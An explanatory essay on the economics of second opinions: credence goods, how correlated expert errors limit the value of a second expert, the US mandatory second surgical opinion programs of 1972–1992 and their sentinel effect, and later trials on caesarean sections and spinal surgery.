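# Second opinions, diagnostic effort and the economics of expert search

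## What a second opinion can do, and the arithmetic of two experts

A second opinion is another expert's judgement on the same case. The client may seek it, or a payer or institution may require it. The practice is most familiar in medicine, where a patient takes scans and test results to another specialist, but a car owner does much the same by taking an estimate to another garage. *Second opinions in medical oncology* lists patients, specialists, health institutions and insurers among those who may ask for one, and its definition requires the second opinion to be independent of the first. Independence can be hard to achieve because two experts in one field usually share their training and often work from the same file.

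Clients look for second opinions because they depend on an expert to find out what they need, and very often the same expert sells it to them. Economists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, and their terms are useful well outside economics.

### What the client cannot see

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a car's leaking cooler to illustrate three things that can go wrong with a repair. The mechanic can replace a gasket, which is cheap, or the whole cooler, which costs much more. Undertreatment is replacing only the gasket when the cooler itself has failed. Overtreatment is replacing the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough. Overcharging is replacing the gasket but billing for a cooler. The owner can notice only undertreatment, because the leak returns within days, whereas the car runs well after overtreatment or overcharging.

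A service of this sort is a credence good, meaning that its buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed. If a car works with a new cooler, for example, its owner cannot tell from that whether the old one was sound. The term comes from Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Most purchases are easier to judge. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) give the examples of clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it.

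Dulleck and Kerschbamer's earlier survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), opens with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part proves that he replaced something, but only an owner who can tell a failed part from a good one can see whether the replacement was necessary, and such an owner has little need for a mechanic's diagnosis. The survey also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this gap if surgeons oversell to people who cannot judge whether they need surgery, though it could also arise if medical families dislike surgery more.

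So far we have assumed that the expert knows what the client needs, and the only doubt has been whether he will tell the truth. But finding out takes work. A mechanic can spend an hour testing the cooler under pressure, or he can glance at the puddle and guess. This work is called diagnostic effort, and the client usually cannot observe it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set it aside in a footnote as a problem less specific to credence goods, while Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) made it the centre of their model in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*. It matters here because the client will hear the same "You need a new cooler" from a careful mechanic who has made a mistake, a lazy one who has guessed and a crooked one who has lied.

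The owner can ask another expert, but doing so has a search cost, which is the money, time and delay of one more consultation. For a car, that means another inspection fee, perhaps a tow, and a day or two without the car. In medicine the sums are larger. *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* (MPR News, 2015) reports that the Cleveland Clinic charged $565 for an online second opinion and $745 for one that included a review of the pathology, and that many insurers would not pay to repeat a test. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026), a review of sixty publications, also lists delayed treatment as a drawback. Search costs also affect how experts treat clients in general. In the model in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993), experts are more likely to be disciplined by customers who shop around when search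 and diagnosis costs are low, and by concern for their own reputation when those costs are high.

### Correction, deterrence and a rival price

"The value of a second opinion" refers to at least three quantities, though people tend to speak of it as one. Evidence for one of these quantities can be worthless as evidence for another.

A second opinion may correct an honest mistake, as when one mechanic looks carefully but gets the fault wrong and another finds the perished gasket. To measure this benefit, a researcher has to compare both recommendations with independent evidence of the truth, such as the dismantled cooler, the tissue the surgeon removed or the patient's health some years later. Counting how often the second expert contradicts the first is not enough. Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher who co-authored two studies that made such counts, explained the difficulty to MPR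 News by asking what the real diagnosis was at the end: "The first one or the second one? Or maybe both are wrong." Eleven years later, Jahanzeb still found that the literature had explored long-term outcomes very little.

A second opinion may also deter. A mechanic who expects a rival to inspect the car may recommend the gasket from the start, or may do the pressure test that he would otherwise have skipped. This benefit does not require that the client ever visit the rival; the prospect is enough. When deterrence works well, the second expert mostly agrees with the first, because the first has behaved, and anyone who counts changed recommendations will conclude that the second opinions were a waste of money. The right comparison is between experts who expect a check and similar experts who do not. (Students of insurance programs call the difference the sentinel effect.)

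Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether the prospect of a second opinion changes what dentists recommend, in a Swiss field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review. One patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists. He told some of them that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists gave free advice, and that he was waiting for a reply. Of the dentists who heard this, 27% recommended treatment, compared with 29% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is a clean test, but of a rather weak threat, because a dentist may care much less about an anonymous website than about a colleague across the street.

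A second opinion can also lower the price. Another garage may agree that the car needs a new cooler and offer to fit it for less. The client saves money even if both mechanics are wrong about the cooler, so lower bills are not evidence of better diagnosis. In a laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues ran in 2011, buyers who could choose among several sellers paid less and traded more often, but they were no better protected from undertreatment. When sellers were not liable for the result and buyers could not verify what they had received, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%.

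Price shopping can even discourage experts from diagnosing. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) considers a customer who gets a diagnosis from an expert and then buys the part from a discounter who does not diagnose. An expert who has to recover the cost of the pressure test through the price of the gasket will lose that customer's business, and so has no reason to do the test.

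The second expert also has something to sell. *Doing Less for More* (2025) presents a model in which customers on their second visit accept a recommendation of serious treatment, since the alternative is to leave the problem unsolved. An opportunistic expert who knows he is second therefore always recommends the serious treatment, whatever he finds. Real customers can often go to a third garage, but two sellers with the same incentive will still tend to mislead the same people. A customer with a bad gasket may be told twice to buy a new cooler, even though neither mechanic misdiagnosed the problem.

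### Two experts and a yes/no question

How much a second expert can add depends on how often both go wrong together, and a little algebra makes this exact. Let two experts answer the same yes/no question (does this cooler need replacing?), and let each be wrong with probability *e*. Score an expert 1 when wrong and 0 when right. The score has mean *e* and variance *e*(1 − *e*). Write J for the probability of a joint error, a case that both get wrong. By the ordinary definition of a correlation coefficient, the error correlation is

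ρ = (J − e²) / (e(1 − e)),

and so

**J = e² + ρe(1 − e).**

In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) uses the same relation for the chance that two jurors both vote correctly. The relation also holds for errors, because swapping "right" and "wrong" for both jurors does not change the correlation.

The experts disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The first is wrong and the second right with probability *e* − J, and the reverse has the same probability, so

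**Disagreement = 2(e − J).**

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents, models correlated agents as all sharing one verdict with probability ρ and judging independently otherwise. For two experts, this gives a joint error of ρe + (1 − ρ)e², which is the first formula rearranged. On this reading, a correlation of 0.5 means that the client pays two experts for a single judgement in half of all cases.

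Now let each expert be wrong in 20% of cases.

| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Disagree | Both right | Second wrong, if the first is wrong | Both wrong, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 68% | 40% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% | 60% | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8% | 76% | 80% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

If two experts each get 20% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 4 cases out of 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong in 12. The second expert's overall error rate is still 20%, but she is wrong in 12 of the 20 cases that the first expert gets wrong, or 60%, and those are the cases where the client needs her.

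Agreement between experts also loses most of its value when their errors are correlated. If two experts are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their agreement lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 6%. At a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the chance only to 14%, though the client will probably feel just as reassured. Some experts also agree out of politeness. Jahanzeb reports an interview study with 26 Dutch oncologists and haematologists in which doctors giving second opinions avoided mentioning minor discrepancies to protect their relations with the referring physician.

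Disagreement is more informative, but its value is limited. When two experts disagree on a yes/no question, the client learns that exactly one of them is wrong, but if their error rates are equal, either is as likely to be the one. A client who always follows the second expert is wrong in 20% of cases, the same as with the first expert alone. Tossing a coin whenever they differ does no better, because the error rate is then J plus half the disagreement rate, which equals *e* at any value of ρ. A second opinion from an equally good expert therefore does not by itself reduce the error rate.

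A second opinion reduces the error rate when there is some way to settle disagreements. If a further test always shows who was right, errors remain only where both experts are wrong: 4% of cases with independent experts and 12% at a correlation of 0.5. A third expert helps less than such a test. If all three are independent and equally skilled, the third settles the 32 disagreements in every 100 cases and gets 6.4 of them wrong, for a total error rate of 10.4%.

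With three correlated experts the result is less certain, because *e* and ρ determine every probability for two experts but not for three. At a correlation of 0.5, if all three share one verdict half the time and otherwise judge independently, a majority vote is wrong in 15.2% of cases. Under the assumptions of Kaniovski's first theorem, which allow only pairwise correlation, the figure is 24.8%, and the client would do better to ask only one expert.

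A client can also adopt a rule that does not depend on knowing which expert is right, such as replacing the cooler only if both mechanics recommend it. This avoids some needless replacements but leaves some failing coolers in place. It makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as is often true in surgery.

The formulas are simplifications, because real experts differ in skill and most miss real faults at a different rate than they report nonexistent ones. The parameter ρ measures how much two experts tend to fail on the same cases, but not why they do. Finding the reasons, such as some cases being hard for everybody, takes experiments like the one Knight and Leveson ran on software.

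Two experts' reports show when they disagree, but when they agree, the reports don't show whether both are right or both are wrong until the truth is known. Suppose that two experts disagree in 16% of cases. They may each be wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, in which case both are wrong in 12% of cases. Or their errors may be independent, with each expert wrong about 8.8% of the time, in which case both are wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. A client or an insurer cannot tell from the reports alone which pair they have hired.

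## Mandatory second surgical opinions in the United States, 1972–1992

In 1972 Dr. Eugene McCarthy started a program in New York that sent patients to a second surgeon before elective (non-urgent) operations. It was a joint venture between Cornell and a Taft–Hartley fund, a benefit fund run jointly by a union and employers. Employers and state governments took up the idea, and by 1985 McCarthy estimated that 15 to 20 million Americans had a mandatory second-opinion program in their health benefits. Federal auditors had by then urged the government to require second opinions throughout Medicare, which mainly insures the elderly, and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, but in 1992 they advised against requiring them in Medicaid.

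Much of what we know about the programs comes from those auditors. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (February 1992) covers the programs' history and the evidence on their effects. A companion volume, *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, sets out the rules state by state. McCarthy's own account, given to senators in March 1985, appears in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985). He was hardly a neutral witness, since he had spent fourteen years running the programs he was evaluating.

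### How the programs worked

Under a voluntary program, the payer covered a second opinion and paid for the operation whether or not the patient got one. Under a mandatory program, a patient who skipped the second opinion lost some or all of the coverage for the operation. Both kinds of program left it to the patient to get the second opinion and required nothing of the first surgeon.

McCarthy's staff arranged the appointment and gave the patient a choice of doctors. At least half of the patients asked the staff not to tell their own doctor. McCarthy thought they feared reprisal, although he said he had never known a doctor to object. Norman Harberger, an executive at the chemical company Rohm & Haas, told the senators that union leaders had told his firm employees were far more comfortable asking for a second opinion because their insurance required it than because they doubted the first.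 The awkwardness of doubting one's doctor is also a search cost, and a requirement can remove it even if the fee and the delay remain.

Michigan began requiring second opinions in its Medicaid program in 1976. Massachusetts did so in 1976 according to the Inspector General, or 1977 according to other sources. By 1990, 14 states had mandatory programs. Oregon required second opinions for all elective inpatient operations, Colorado and Indiana for 27 procedures each, and Washington for two. Hysterectomy, tonsillectomy and gall bladder removal appeared on the most lists. Nine states said they had chosen frequent and expensive operations using the data they had when they started, but few later revised their lists, and some lists had not changed since the early 1980s.

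Ten of the 14 states paid nothing for an operation if the patient had not obtained a second opinion. Pennsylvania paid the surgeon and the hospital half. Tennessee, Washington and Wisconsin paid the hospital but not the surgeon, which gave the surgeon a reason to remind the patient to get the second opinion.

In five of the 14 states with mandatory programs, Medicaid paid for the operation only if the second surgeon agreed that it was necessary. In the other nine, patients had to get a second opinion, but Medicaid paid whether or not the second surgeon agreed.

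The second surgeon was supposed to be independent, and most states restricted who could give the second opinion. Six required the surgeon to be certified by a specialty board or eligible for certification. Seven kept a panel and accepted opinions only from its members. Seven barred the second surgeon from performing the operation, so unlike the second expert in *Doing Less for More*, he could not sell the treatment he recommended. Eleven restricted business ties between the two doctors. Missouri and Tennessee had no restrictions.

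None of these rules helps when two honest surgeons share a mistaken habit. Larry Penberthy, an engineer and mountaineer from Seattle, told the senators that in 1977 a cardiologist had practically ordered him to have a heart bypass within ten days. Penberthy consulted more doctors, and by his account five of the six missed two well-developed arteries, visible on film, that were carrying blood around his blockages. "A second opinion is not enough," he said, because the second doctor may follow the same "surgical fad" as the first, or may be his partner. We should be careful with his story, because the committee had invited patients who avoided surgery and did well, and those who avoided it and died could not testify. But McCarthy said that one of two neighbouring counties had 600% more operations than the other, which suggests that surgical habits were local. A patient who gets both opinions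 in the same county may therefore see two surgeons with the same habit.

Medicare's second-opinion program was voluntary. After hearings in 1976 and 1977, a House subcommittee known as the Moss Committee asked the government to promptly set up independent second opinions to confirm the need for elective surgery in both Medicare and Medicaid. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare and the federal side of Medicaid, responded in September 1978 with a national program. In a brochure, the Health Care Financing Administration (1989) told patients that Medicare would pay 80% of reasonable charges for a second opinion, and for a third if necessary, and gave a free telephone number for finding a specialist. Medicare still offers this coverage. According to Medicare's *Second surgical opinions*, the patient pays 20% after meeting the deductible, and Medicare covers a third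 opinion when the first two differ.

### Why the nonconfirmation rates differ so much

The nonconfirmation rate is the share of second opinions that do not endorse the first expert's recommendation. Advocates quoted it as a measure of unnecessary surgery. It ranged from less than 1% to 30%.

| Patients | Second opinion | Nonconfirmation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car workers' plan in Michigan, 1975–1982 | voluntary | 30% |
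| New York patients who came forward themselves | voluntary | about 24% |
| McCarthy's New York figure, dated 1974 | probably mandatory | 18.7% |
| McCarthy's mandatory programs, up to 1985 | mandatory | 14–18% |
| Massachusetts Medicaid, before 1990 | mandatory | 14.5% |
| Michigan Medicaid, about 1990 | mandatory | 10.6% |
| Average of eight state Medicaid programs, about 1990 | mandatory | 4.9% |
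| Oregon Medicaid, about 1990 | mandatory | 0.59% |

At least four factors besides surgeons' ability affect the rate, and only some of them relate to the quality of the first recommendations. The difference between Michigan and Oregon therefore does not mean that Michigan's surgeons were fifty times worse, or even eighteen times worse.

Voluntary and mandatory programs draw different patients. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) observed that mandatory programs tend to have much higher confirmation rates. We should expect this, because people who take a day off to see another surgeon usually have a reason to doubt the first, such as mild symptoms or a hasty examination, while a requirement also brings in patients whose need for surgery no surgeon would question. The 30% among the car workers therefore describes doubtful cases, and it would be a mistake to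 apply it to American surgery in general.

A program's rate of disagreement also depended on which operations it covered. In Massachusetts, second surgeons declined to confirm 4% of gall bladder operations and 26% of disc operations. At those rates, a program that saw nine gall bladder patients for every disc patient would have an overall rate of about 6%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 24%, even though the rate for each operation was the same. Harberger reported a similar spread at Owens-Illinois, a private employer that required second opinions on 13 procedures. Second surgeons there disagreed in about half of varicose vein cases and 40% of breast and back cases, but in only 10% to 20% of cases for hysterectomies, tonsils, prostates, knees and gall bladders. The mix of operations helps explain Oregon's very low rate, because Oregon sent every elective inpatient operation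 for review, including those that surgeons rarely disagree about.

The nonconfirmation rate depends on what counts as a no. A 1979 study found a rate of 25% when it sorted opinions into yes and no, but only 8% of the opinions firmly rejected surgery. The other 17% must have been milder. A consultant might, for example, advise waiting six months, trying drugs first or having another scan. The Institute of Medicine used "confirm" to cover any second opinion that "does not reject some form of surgical intervention", so a consultant who wanted a smaller operation would count as agreeing. A nonconfirmation also does not imply a changed diagnosis, since two surgeons can agree that a disc has slipped but disagree about whether to operate.

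Payment rules may also have affected nonconfirmation rates. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted that the five states with the highest rates all paid for surgery regardless of the second opinion, while the three with the lowest rates (Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota) refused to pay after a nonconfirmation. A strict payment rule could lower the rate by discouraging surgeons from proposing doubtful operations, since they would lose the fee if the second surgeon disagreed. It could also make second surgeons reluctant to disagree, since that would deprive a patient of treatment. The program would be working well in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The comparison cannot show which happened, and payment may not explain the difference at all, because Oregon and Colorado also had very long lists of covered operations, while Washington, with one of the highest rates, had the shortest.

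The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes the 18.7% nonconfirmation rate to a 1974 report by McCarthy, along with savings of $2.63 for every dollar spent, but doesn't say which patients the rate describes. It most likely describes patients who were required to get a second opinion, though the evidence is indirect. In his testimony McCarthy gave the same $2.63 as the return on mandatory programs. He put nonconfirmation in his mandatory programs at 14% to 18%, which is much closer to 18.7% than the 24% or 30% for volunteers. The 1974 date is a little odd, because McCarthy's program was then two years old and his outcome studies followed patients for as long as five years.

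An insurer's return was smaller than the $2.63 per dollar suggests. McCarthy attributed two-thirds of the benefit to medical savings, or about $1.75 per dollar, and one-third to productivity, presumably because people who avoid surgery miss less work. Some of the later savings had nothing to do with whether surgery was needed. In his national program of 1985, second surgeons confirmed five out of every six cases, but 17% of the confirmed operations could move from a hospital to an outpatient clinic, which saves the payer money without correcting a mistaken recommendation.

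### What patients did after a no

McCarthy followed patients whose second surgeon had not confirmed the need for an operation, and reported that between two-thirds and almost 80% of them never had it. In the Medicaid programs in Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington, only about half of such patients went without the surgery.

The difference greatly affects the cost of the scheme. For every 1,000 second opinions in Michigan, the second surgeon declined to confirm 106 operations and about 53 of those patients did not have surgery, so the state paid for about 19 consultations for each operation avoided. On McCarthy's figures, 1,000 second opinions prevented between 93 and 144 operations, or one for every 7 to 11 consultations. Both calculations overstate the programs' effect, because some patients decide against surgery without a second opinion. Correcting for this would require knowing how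 many patients backed out after a *confirming* opinion.

They also do not show whether the patients who backed out were right to. When two equally good surgeons disagree, either is as likely to be wrong. McCarthy's program offered a free third opinion to break the tie, but hardly anyone took it. In over 128,000 second opinions, he had seen fewer than 500 third ones. If the second surgeon disagreed in about one case in six, as in the national program, there were some 21,000 disagreements, and fewer than one in forty went to a third surgeon.

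McCarthy took this as a sign that patients were satisfied, and perhaps they were. But it means that patients settled nearly all the disagreements themselves, based on trust in the first surgeon, fear of surgery, or how bad the pain was that month. Their choices therefore don't show which surgeon had read the case correctly. These are still good reasons for a patient to have, since it is her body, as the Medicare brochure pointed out, and where the choice depends on preference, the second opinion has given her something valuable.

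### The sentinel effect

In the early 1980s HCFA paid the research firm Abt Associates to evaluate Medicare's voluntary demonstration programs and the mandatory Medicaid program in Massachusetts. Abt concluded that only mandatory programs could save money. In Massachusetts the number of operations had fallen by 20%, a reduction Abt valued at about $1 million a year.

Could second surgeons have prevented that many operations by saying no? Let the surgeons of Massachusetts perform 100 operations of the covered kinds before the program starts. Once it starts they recommend R operations, the second surgeon fails to confirm 14.5% of them, and a fraction *f* of those patients go ahead anyway. Then

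**Operations performed = R × (1 − 0.145 × (1 − f)).**

For the number of operations to fall from 100 to 80, surgeons must also have recommended fewer operations (R). If every patient followed the second surgeon's advice (*f* = 0), R would be 93.6, about 6% lower than before. If half of the patients advised against surgery had it anyway (*f* = 0.5), as Massachusetts reported around 1990, R would be 86.3. In that case, patients who declined surgery after the second opinion account for about 6 of the drop of 20, and surgeons never proposed the other 14 operations.

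The HHS Office of Inspector General attributed the success of mandatory programs to this sentinel effect, in which doctors "recommend fewer surgeries because they know their decisions will be reviewed". McCarthy said that surgical claims typically fell by 10% to 18% at companies that adopted his programs. He also cited the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, where hysterectomies fell by more than half after a medical committee began monitoring the reasons for them. As McCarthy described it, the committee monitored surgeons and did not advise patients, so a fall that large is hard to explain unless surgeons changed what they did.

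Our calculation takes the 20% at face value and counts everything that the refusals cannot explain as deterrence. But some patients may have given up because they needed another appointment, and some surgeons may have switched to procedures that were not on the list. Surgery rates may also have been changing for other reasons, and the direction of the resulting error depends on the date. McCarthy's national figures show operations per person rising by about 40% between 1971 and 1980, so an early program that held the rate steady would have prevented operations, but a before-and-after comparison would have shown no effect. In the 1980s, as the Institute of Medicine pointed out, hospital use was falling generally, so simple before-and-after studies of any review program risked crediting it with a decline that had other causes.

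Still, the sentinel effect explains why voluntary programs achieved so little, which the refusals cannot. McCarthy put their uptake at 1% to 3% of eligible surgical patients, and Senator John Heinz, who chaired the hearing, put it at 2% or less. Other estimates ran from 2% to 5%. Use was not extensive even in a trial in which Medicare waived the patient's share of the fee, so cost was probably not the main obstacle.

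If a surgeon recommends 1,000 operations under a voluntary program, 2% of his patients seek a second opinion, and 30% of those opinions go against him, he is contradicted 6 times. If a mandatory program requires all 1,000 patients to get a second opinion and 15% go against him, he is contradicted 150 times. The mandatory program produces 25 times as many disagreements even though its nonconfirmation rate is half as high. Six contradictions in 1,000 recommendations would be unlikely to change a surgeon's practice, particularly as many of those patients would never tell him they had sought a second opinion.

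A fall in surgery is good only if the operations no longer done were unnecessary. A surgeon who wants to avoid a dispute will drop the cases that a colleague might question. Some of those patients are better off without surgery, but it might have helped others. The Institute of Medicine found no empirical research on how private review programs affected the quality of care. The 20% fall that Abt reported may therefore have greatly benefited patients, or it may have saved Massachusetts money while harming some of them.

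### Why the requirement went out of favour

Inspector General Richard Kusserow recommended in 1983 that HCFA make second opinions mandatory in both Medicare and Medicaid, and estimated that this would save $157 million a year. Seven states then had mandatory programs, and three claimed substantial savings. HCFA refused, saying there was too little experience to go on. At the 1985 hearing, Heinz said that second opinions on nine procedures could save Medicare alone up to $1 billion a year, more than six times Kusserow's figure for the two programs together.

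In 1986 the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA) changed its position and proposed a rule requiring every state Medicaid program to mandate second opinions for at least ten common elective operations, unless the program had an equally effective form of review. Congress then delayed the rule by requiring a report first. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Barton and Newhouse, 1989) reviewed the literature as background for that report. HCFA tentatively decided to drop the rule in 1990, and the Inspector General agreed in 1992.

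By then the states had lost enthusiasm for mandatory second opinions. Michigan closed its program in October 1990. State officials told the Inspector General's staff that half of the patients who received a nonconfirming opinion had the surgery anyway, and that the state's existing review of hospital admissions could control elective surgery just as well and more cheaply. They also believed that doctors had grown used to having their decisions reviewed, and that second opinions, though appropriate eleven years earlier, no longer were.

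Wisconsin evaluated its program three times. The program saved money in 1981 and broke even in 1985. A study of two procedures, reported in early 1991, found that the program reduced surgery but saved more than it cost for only one of them. Colorado's results were more encouraging. Populations with a second-opinion program underwent two procedures less often than populations without one. But the populations may have differed in other ways, since patients and hospitals were not randomly assigned to the requirement, unlike in later trials on caesarean sections. The other eleven states had not evaluated their programs in the previous two years.

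Private buyers were losing interest too. Insurers covering more than 47 million people told the Inspector General's staff that they no longer actively marketed second-opinion programs on their own, because second surgeons now usually confirmed the recommendation and the early savings were no longer possible. Companies told the Institute of Medicine that it was wasteful to send every patient to a second surgeon without first screening out the obvious cases. The usual replacement was precertification, in which the surgeon or hospital must notify a reviewer before treatment and the reviewer decides whether the treatment is appropriate. Precertification is cheaper because most patients don't have to see another doctor. By 1990, 34 states and the District of Columbia used it in Medicaid instead of a mandatory second opinion.

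The insurers complained that second opinions frequently agreed with the first. This could mean that second opinions had become a waste of money, or that they were still deterring surgeons from proposing doubtful operations. The nonconfirmation rate in Massachusetts, which fell from 14.5% to somewhere below Michigan's 10.6% by 1990, is consistent with either explanation.

Removing the requirement and seeing whether surgery increases again would distinguish the two. Michigan might have provided such a test, but it replaced the requirement with another check, so its surgeons still expected someone to look at their decisions. Comparing surgeons inside a program with surgeons outside it does not fully settle the question either, because a surgeon who becomes more cautious with insured patients may become more cautious with all patients. The comparison group would then improve too, and the program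 would appear to have no effect. The Institute of Medicine mentioned a similar theory about review programs in general, likening the effect to herd immunity, and noted that nobody had tested it systematically.

Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the whole literature and concluded that the value of second-opinion programs "remains an open question". (Phoebe Lindsey is listed as Barton on the earlier review.) Every study they examined lacked an appropriate control group, counted only some of the costs and outcomes, or was too small or too brief to detect changes in a general population. Their criticism applies to the optimistic early studies as much as the disappointing later ones.

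The Inspector General gave a different account in 1992. He said there had been "clear evidence" in 1986 that mandatory programs saved money and prevented unnecessary surgery, and that it would have been right to require them everywhere then. Because the evidence had since become inconclusive, he thought the rule should be dropped. We think he was right that the rule should be dropped, but he overrated the earlier evidence. Savings may well have declined as doctors adapted, and Wisconsin's three evaluations suggest that they did. But most of the early evidence came from states' reports of their own savings, McCarthy's studies of his own programs, and the one state with a mandatory program in Abt's study. If Lindsey and Newhouse are right about the quality of this evidence, nobody knew in 1986 how much unnecessary surgery second opinions prevented.

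## Later trials of required second opinions: caesarean sections and spinal surgery

Studies of the American programs rarely had a proper control group, but Althabe and colleagues (*Lancet*, 2004) tested a mandatory second opinion before caesarean sections in a randomized trial in Latin America. Caesareans suit such a test because they are credence goods, and a doctor may prefer one for reasons unrelated to the mother's health, such as avoiding a labour that can last all night when a caesarean takes about an hour. *Brazilian doctors' perspective on the second opinion strategy before a C-section* (Osis and Cecatti, 2006) reports that 87% of the Brazilian doctors surveyed during the trial named convenient scheduling as a reason for the rise in caesareans, and 33% named money.

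### Caesarean sections in 34 hospitals

Susan London's *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* (2004) summarises a trial of required second opinions at hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. Each hospital had more than 1,000 births a year and a caesarean rate of at least 15%. The researchers matched similar hospitals and randomly chose which would adopt the requirement for six months. They analysed 149,276 births at 34 hospitals and compared how each group's caesarean rate changed from the six months before the requirement to the six months after.

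At a hospital with the requirement, a doctor who had decided on a non-emergency caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher rank. The second doctor applied written guidelines and discussed the case with the first, who kept the final decision. The second opinion went to the doctor rather than to the patient, as it had in the American programs.

The caesarean rate fell by 1.9 percentage points more at these hospitals than at the comparison hospitals. A systematic review, *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.8 points. The relative fall was about 7%. It came from caesareans performed during labour, which fell by 2.2 points (0.1 to 4.3), or 13%, while the rate of planned caesareans hardly changed. The largest relative falls were in operations for the mother's health (29%), distress in the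 baby (22%) and slow labour (20%). Slow labour in particular is a matter of judgement, so guidelines and a colleague's questions could plausibly make a difference there.

Doctors obtained the second opinion for 88% of non-emergency caesareans. The second doctor agreed 96% of the time, and only 2% of decisions to operate changed as a result. American insurers had given up on second opinions because they so often confirmed the first, and the same reasoning would have justified ending them in the Latin American hospitals.

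In a hospital with 1,000 births and a caesarean rate of 26%, the average before the requirement began, doctors decide to operate about 260 times. If second opinions reverse 2% of those decisions, they prevent about 5 caesareans. The trial's estimate, however, is that the requirement prevented 19, which would mean that the first doctor never proposed the other 14. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 38, so reversals could account for the whole effect.

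We also cannot credit all 14 to the sentinel effect. Hospitals with the requirement received flowcharts for each common reason to operate, and a doctor may follow a flowchart because it is good advice, whether or not a colleague will check. Among Brazilian doctors who thought the requirement had worked, 54% told Osis and Cecatti that the written protocol was its most effective part, and 29% chose the consultant. To separate the effect of the flowcharts from that of the second opinion, researchers would need another group of hospitals with flowcharts and no second doctor.

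### Why the researchers randomized hospitals

If the researchers had randomized women only after a doctor recommended a caesarean, sending half to a second doctor, the trial would have measured only reversals, because operations that doctors never proposed would have appeared in neither half. Randomizing women on admission would not have solved the problem, because the same doctors would have treated both halves and would probably have been equally careful with each. When a whole hospital adopts the requirement and researchers count caesareans among all its births, the count reflects both the operations that a second doctor stopped and those that the first doctor decided against because a second doctor would review them.

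Randomizing whole hospitals makes the estimate less precise. Doctors in one hospital share habits, so a thousand births there are less informative than a thousand births scattered across many hospitals. If all 149,276 births had been independent, the confidence interval would have extended about 0.9 percentage points on either side of the estimate. It actually extended about 1.9 points and only just excluded zero.

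The trial also measured patients' health, which the American evaluations mostly did not. London reports no measurable difference in stillbirths, newborn deaths, maternal deaths or admissions to intensive care. Deaths are so rare that even this trial could have missed a small increase, but the result suggests that most of the caesareans the requirement prevented were not needed for the safety of mothers or babies.

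Doctors in the comparison hospitals also sought second opinions, and similar proportions of women in both groups knew that their doctor had consulted a colleague. Osis and Cecatti found that 11 of the 23 comparison doctors who expected little from the requirement said they already made these decisions with their colleagues. A requirement might therefore have more effect where doctors decide alone, as they often do in private hospitals. Brazil's private hospitals also have higher caesarean rates. But 64% of the Brazilian doctors who had worked under the requirement thought it would not be feasible in private hospitals, most often because doctors there would not accept being questioned.

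In 2018 the World Health Organization recommended combining guidelines with a mandatory second opinion in places with enough money and senior doctors, and graded the evidence as high-certainty. In *Non-clinical interventions to reduce unnecessary caesarean sections*, Opiyo, Kingdon and colleagues (2019) note that the evidence for the new recommendations came from single studies, and ask for confirmation elsewhere. We think the grade is generous, because the confidence interval for the policy's effect nearly includes zero.

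### Spinal surgery: agreement from 0% to 83%

Researchers have studied second opinions on back and neck surgery more often but much less rigorously. Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues (2022), in *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, found twelve studies, none of them randomized trials. They rated eleven as poor and one as fair. Both opinions agreed on the need for surgery in 0% to 83% of cases, depending on the study.

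| Who gave the second opinion | Patients | Agreement on surgery |
|---|---|---|
| American neurosurgery practice, 2011 study | 274 | 83% |
| Brazilian orthopaedic practice | 94 | 62% |
| Another American neurosurgery practice | 155 | 55% |
| Private Brazilian hospital, 2013 study | 399 | 55% |
| American multidisciplinary conference | 100 | 42% |
| American neurosurgery practice, 2013 study by the author of the 2011 one | 183 | 39% |
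| Private Brazilian hospital, 2017 study | 425 | 34% |
| Board at a veterans' health system in Maryland | 11 | 0% |

The 0% comes from eleven patients whose doctors considered them at high risk of a poor outcome, so it can't be generalized to spinal surgery as a whole. The 83% and the 39% come from studies by the same author in 2011 and 2013. The 2011 study counted a disagreement only when the first surgeon's proposed operation was unnecessary. The 2013 study also counted operations that were too extensive or approached the spine from the wrong side, so much of the drop may come from a stricter definition of agreement.

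At the American multidisciplinary conference, the panel and the surgeon agreed on the diagnosis in 96% of cases but on the need for surgery in only 42%. The panel included pain specialists and physical therapists. A panel with different training is less likely to share a surgeon's mistaken habits, which should lower the correlation between its errors and the surgeon's, but it may have biases of its own.

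### What the before-and-after studies can show

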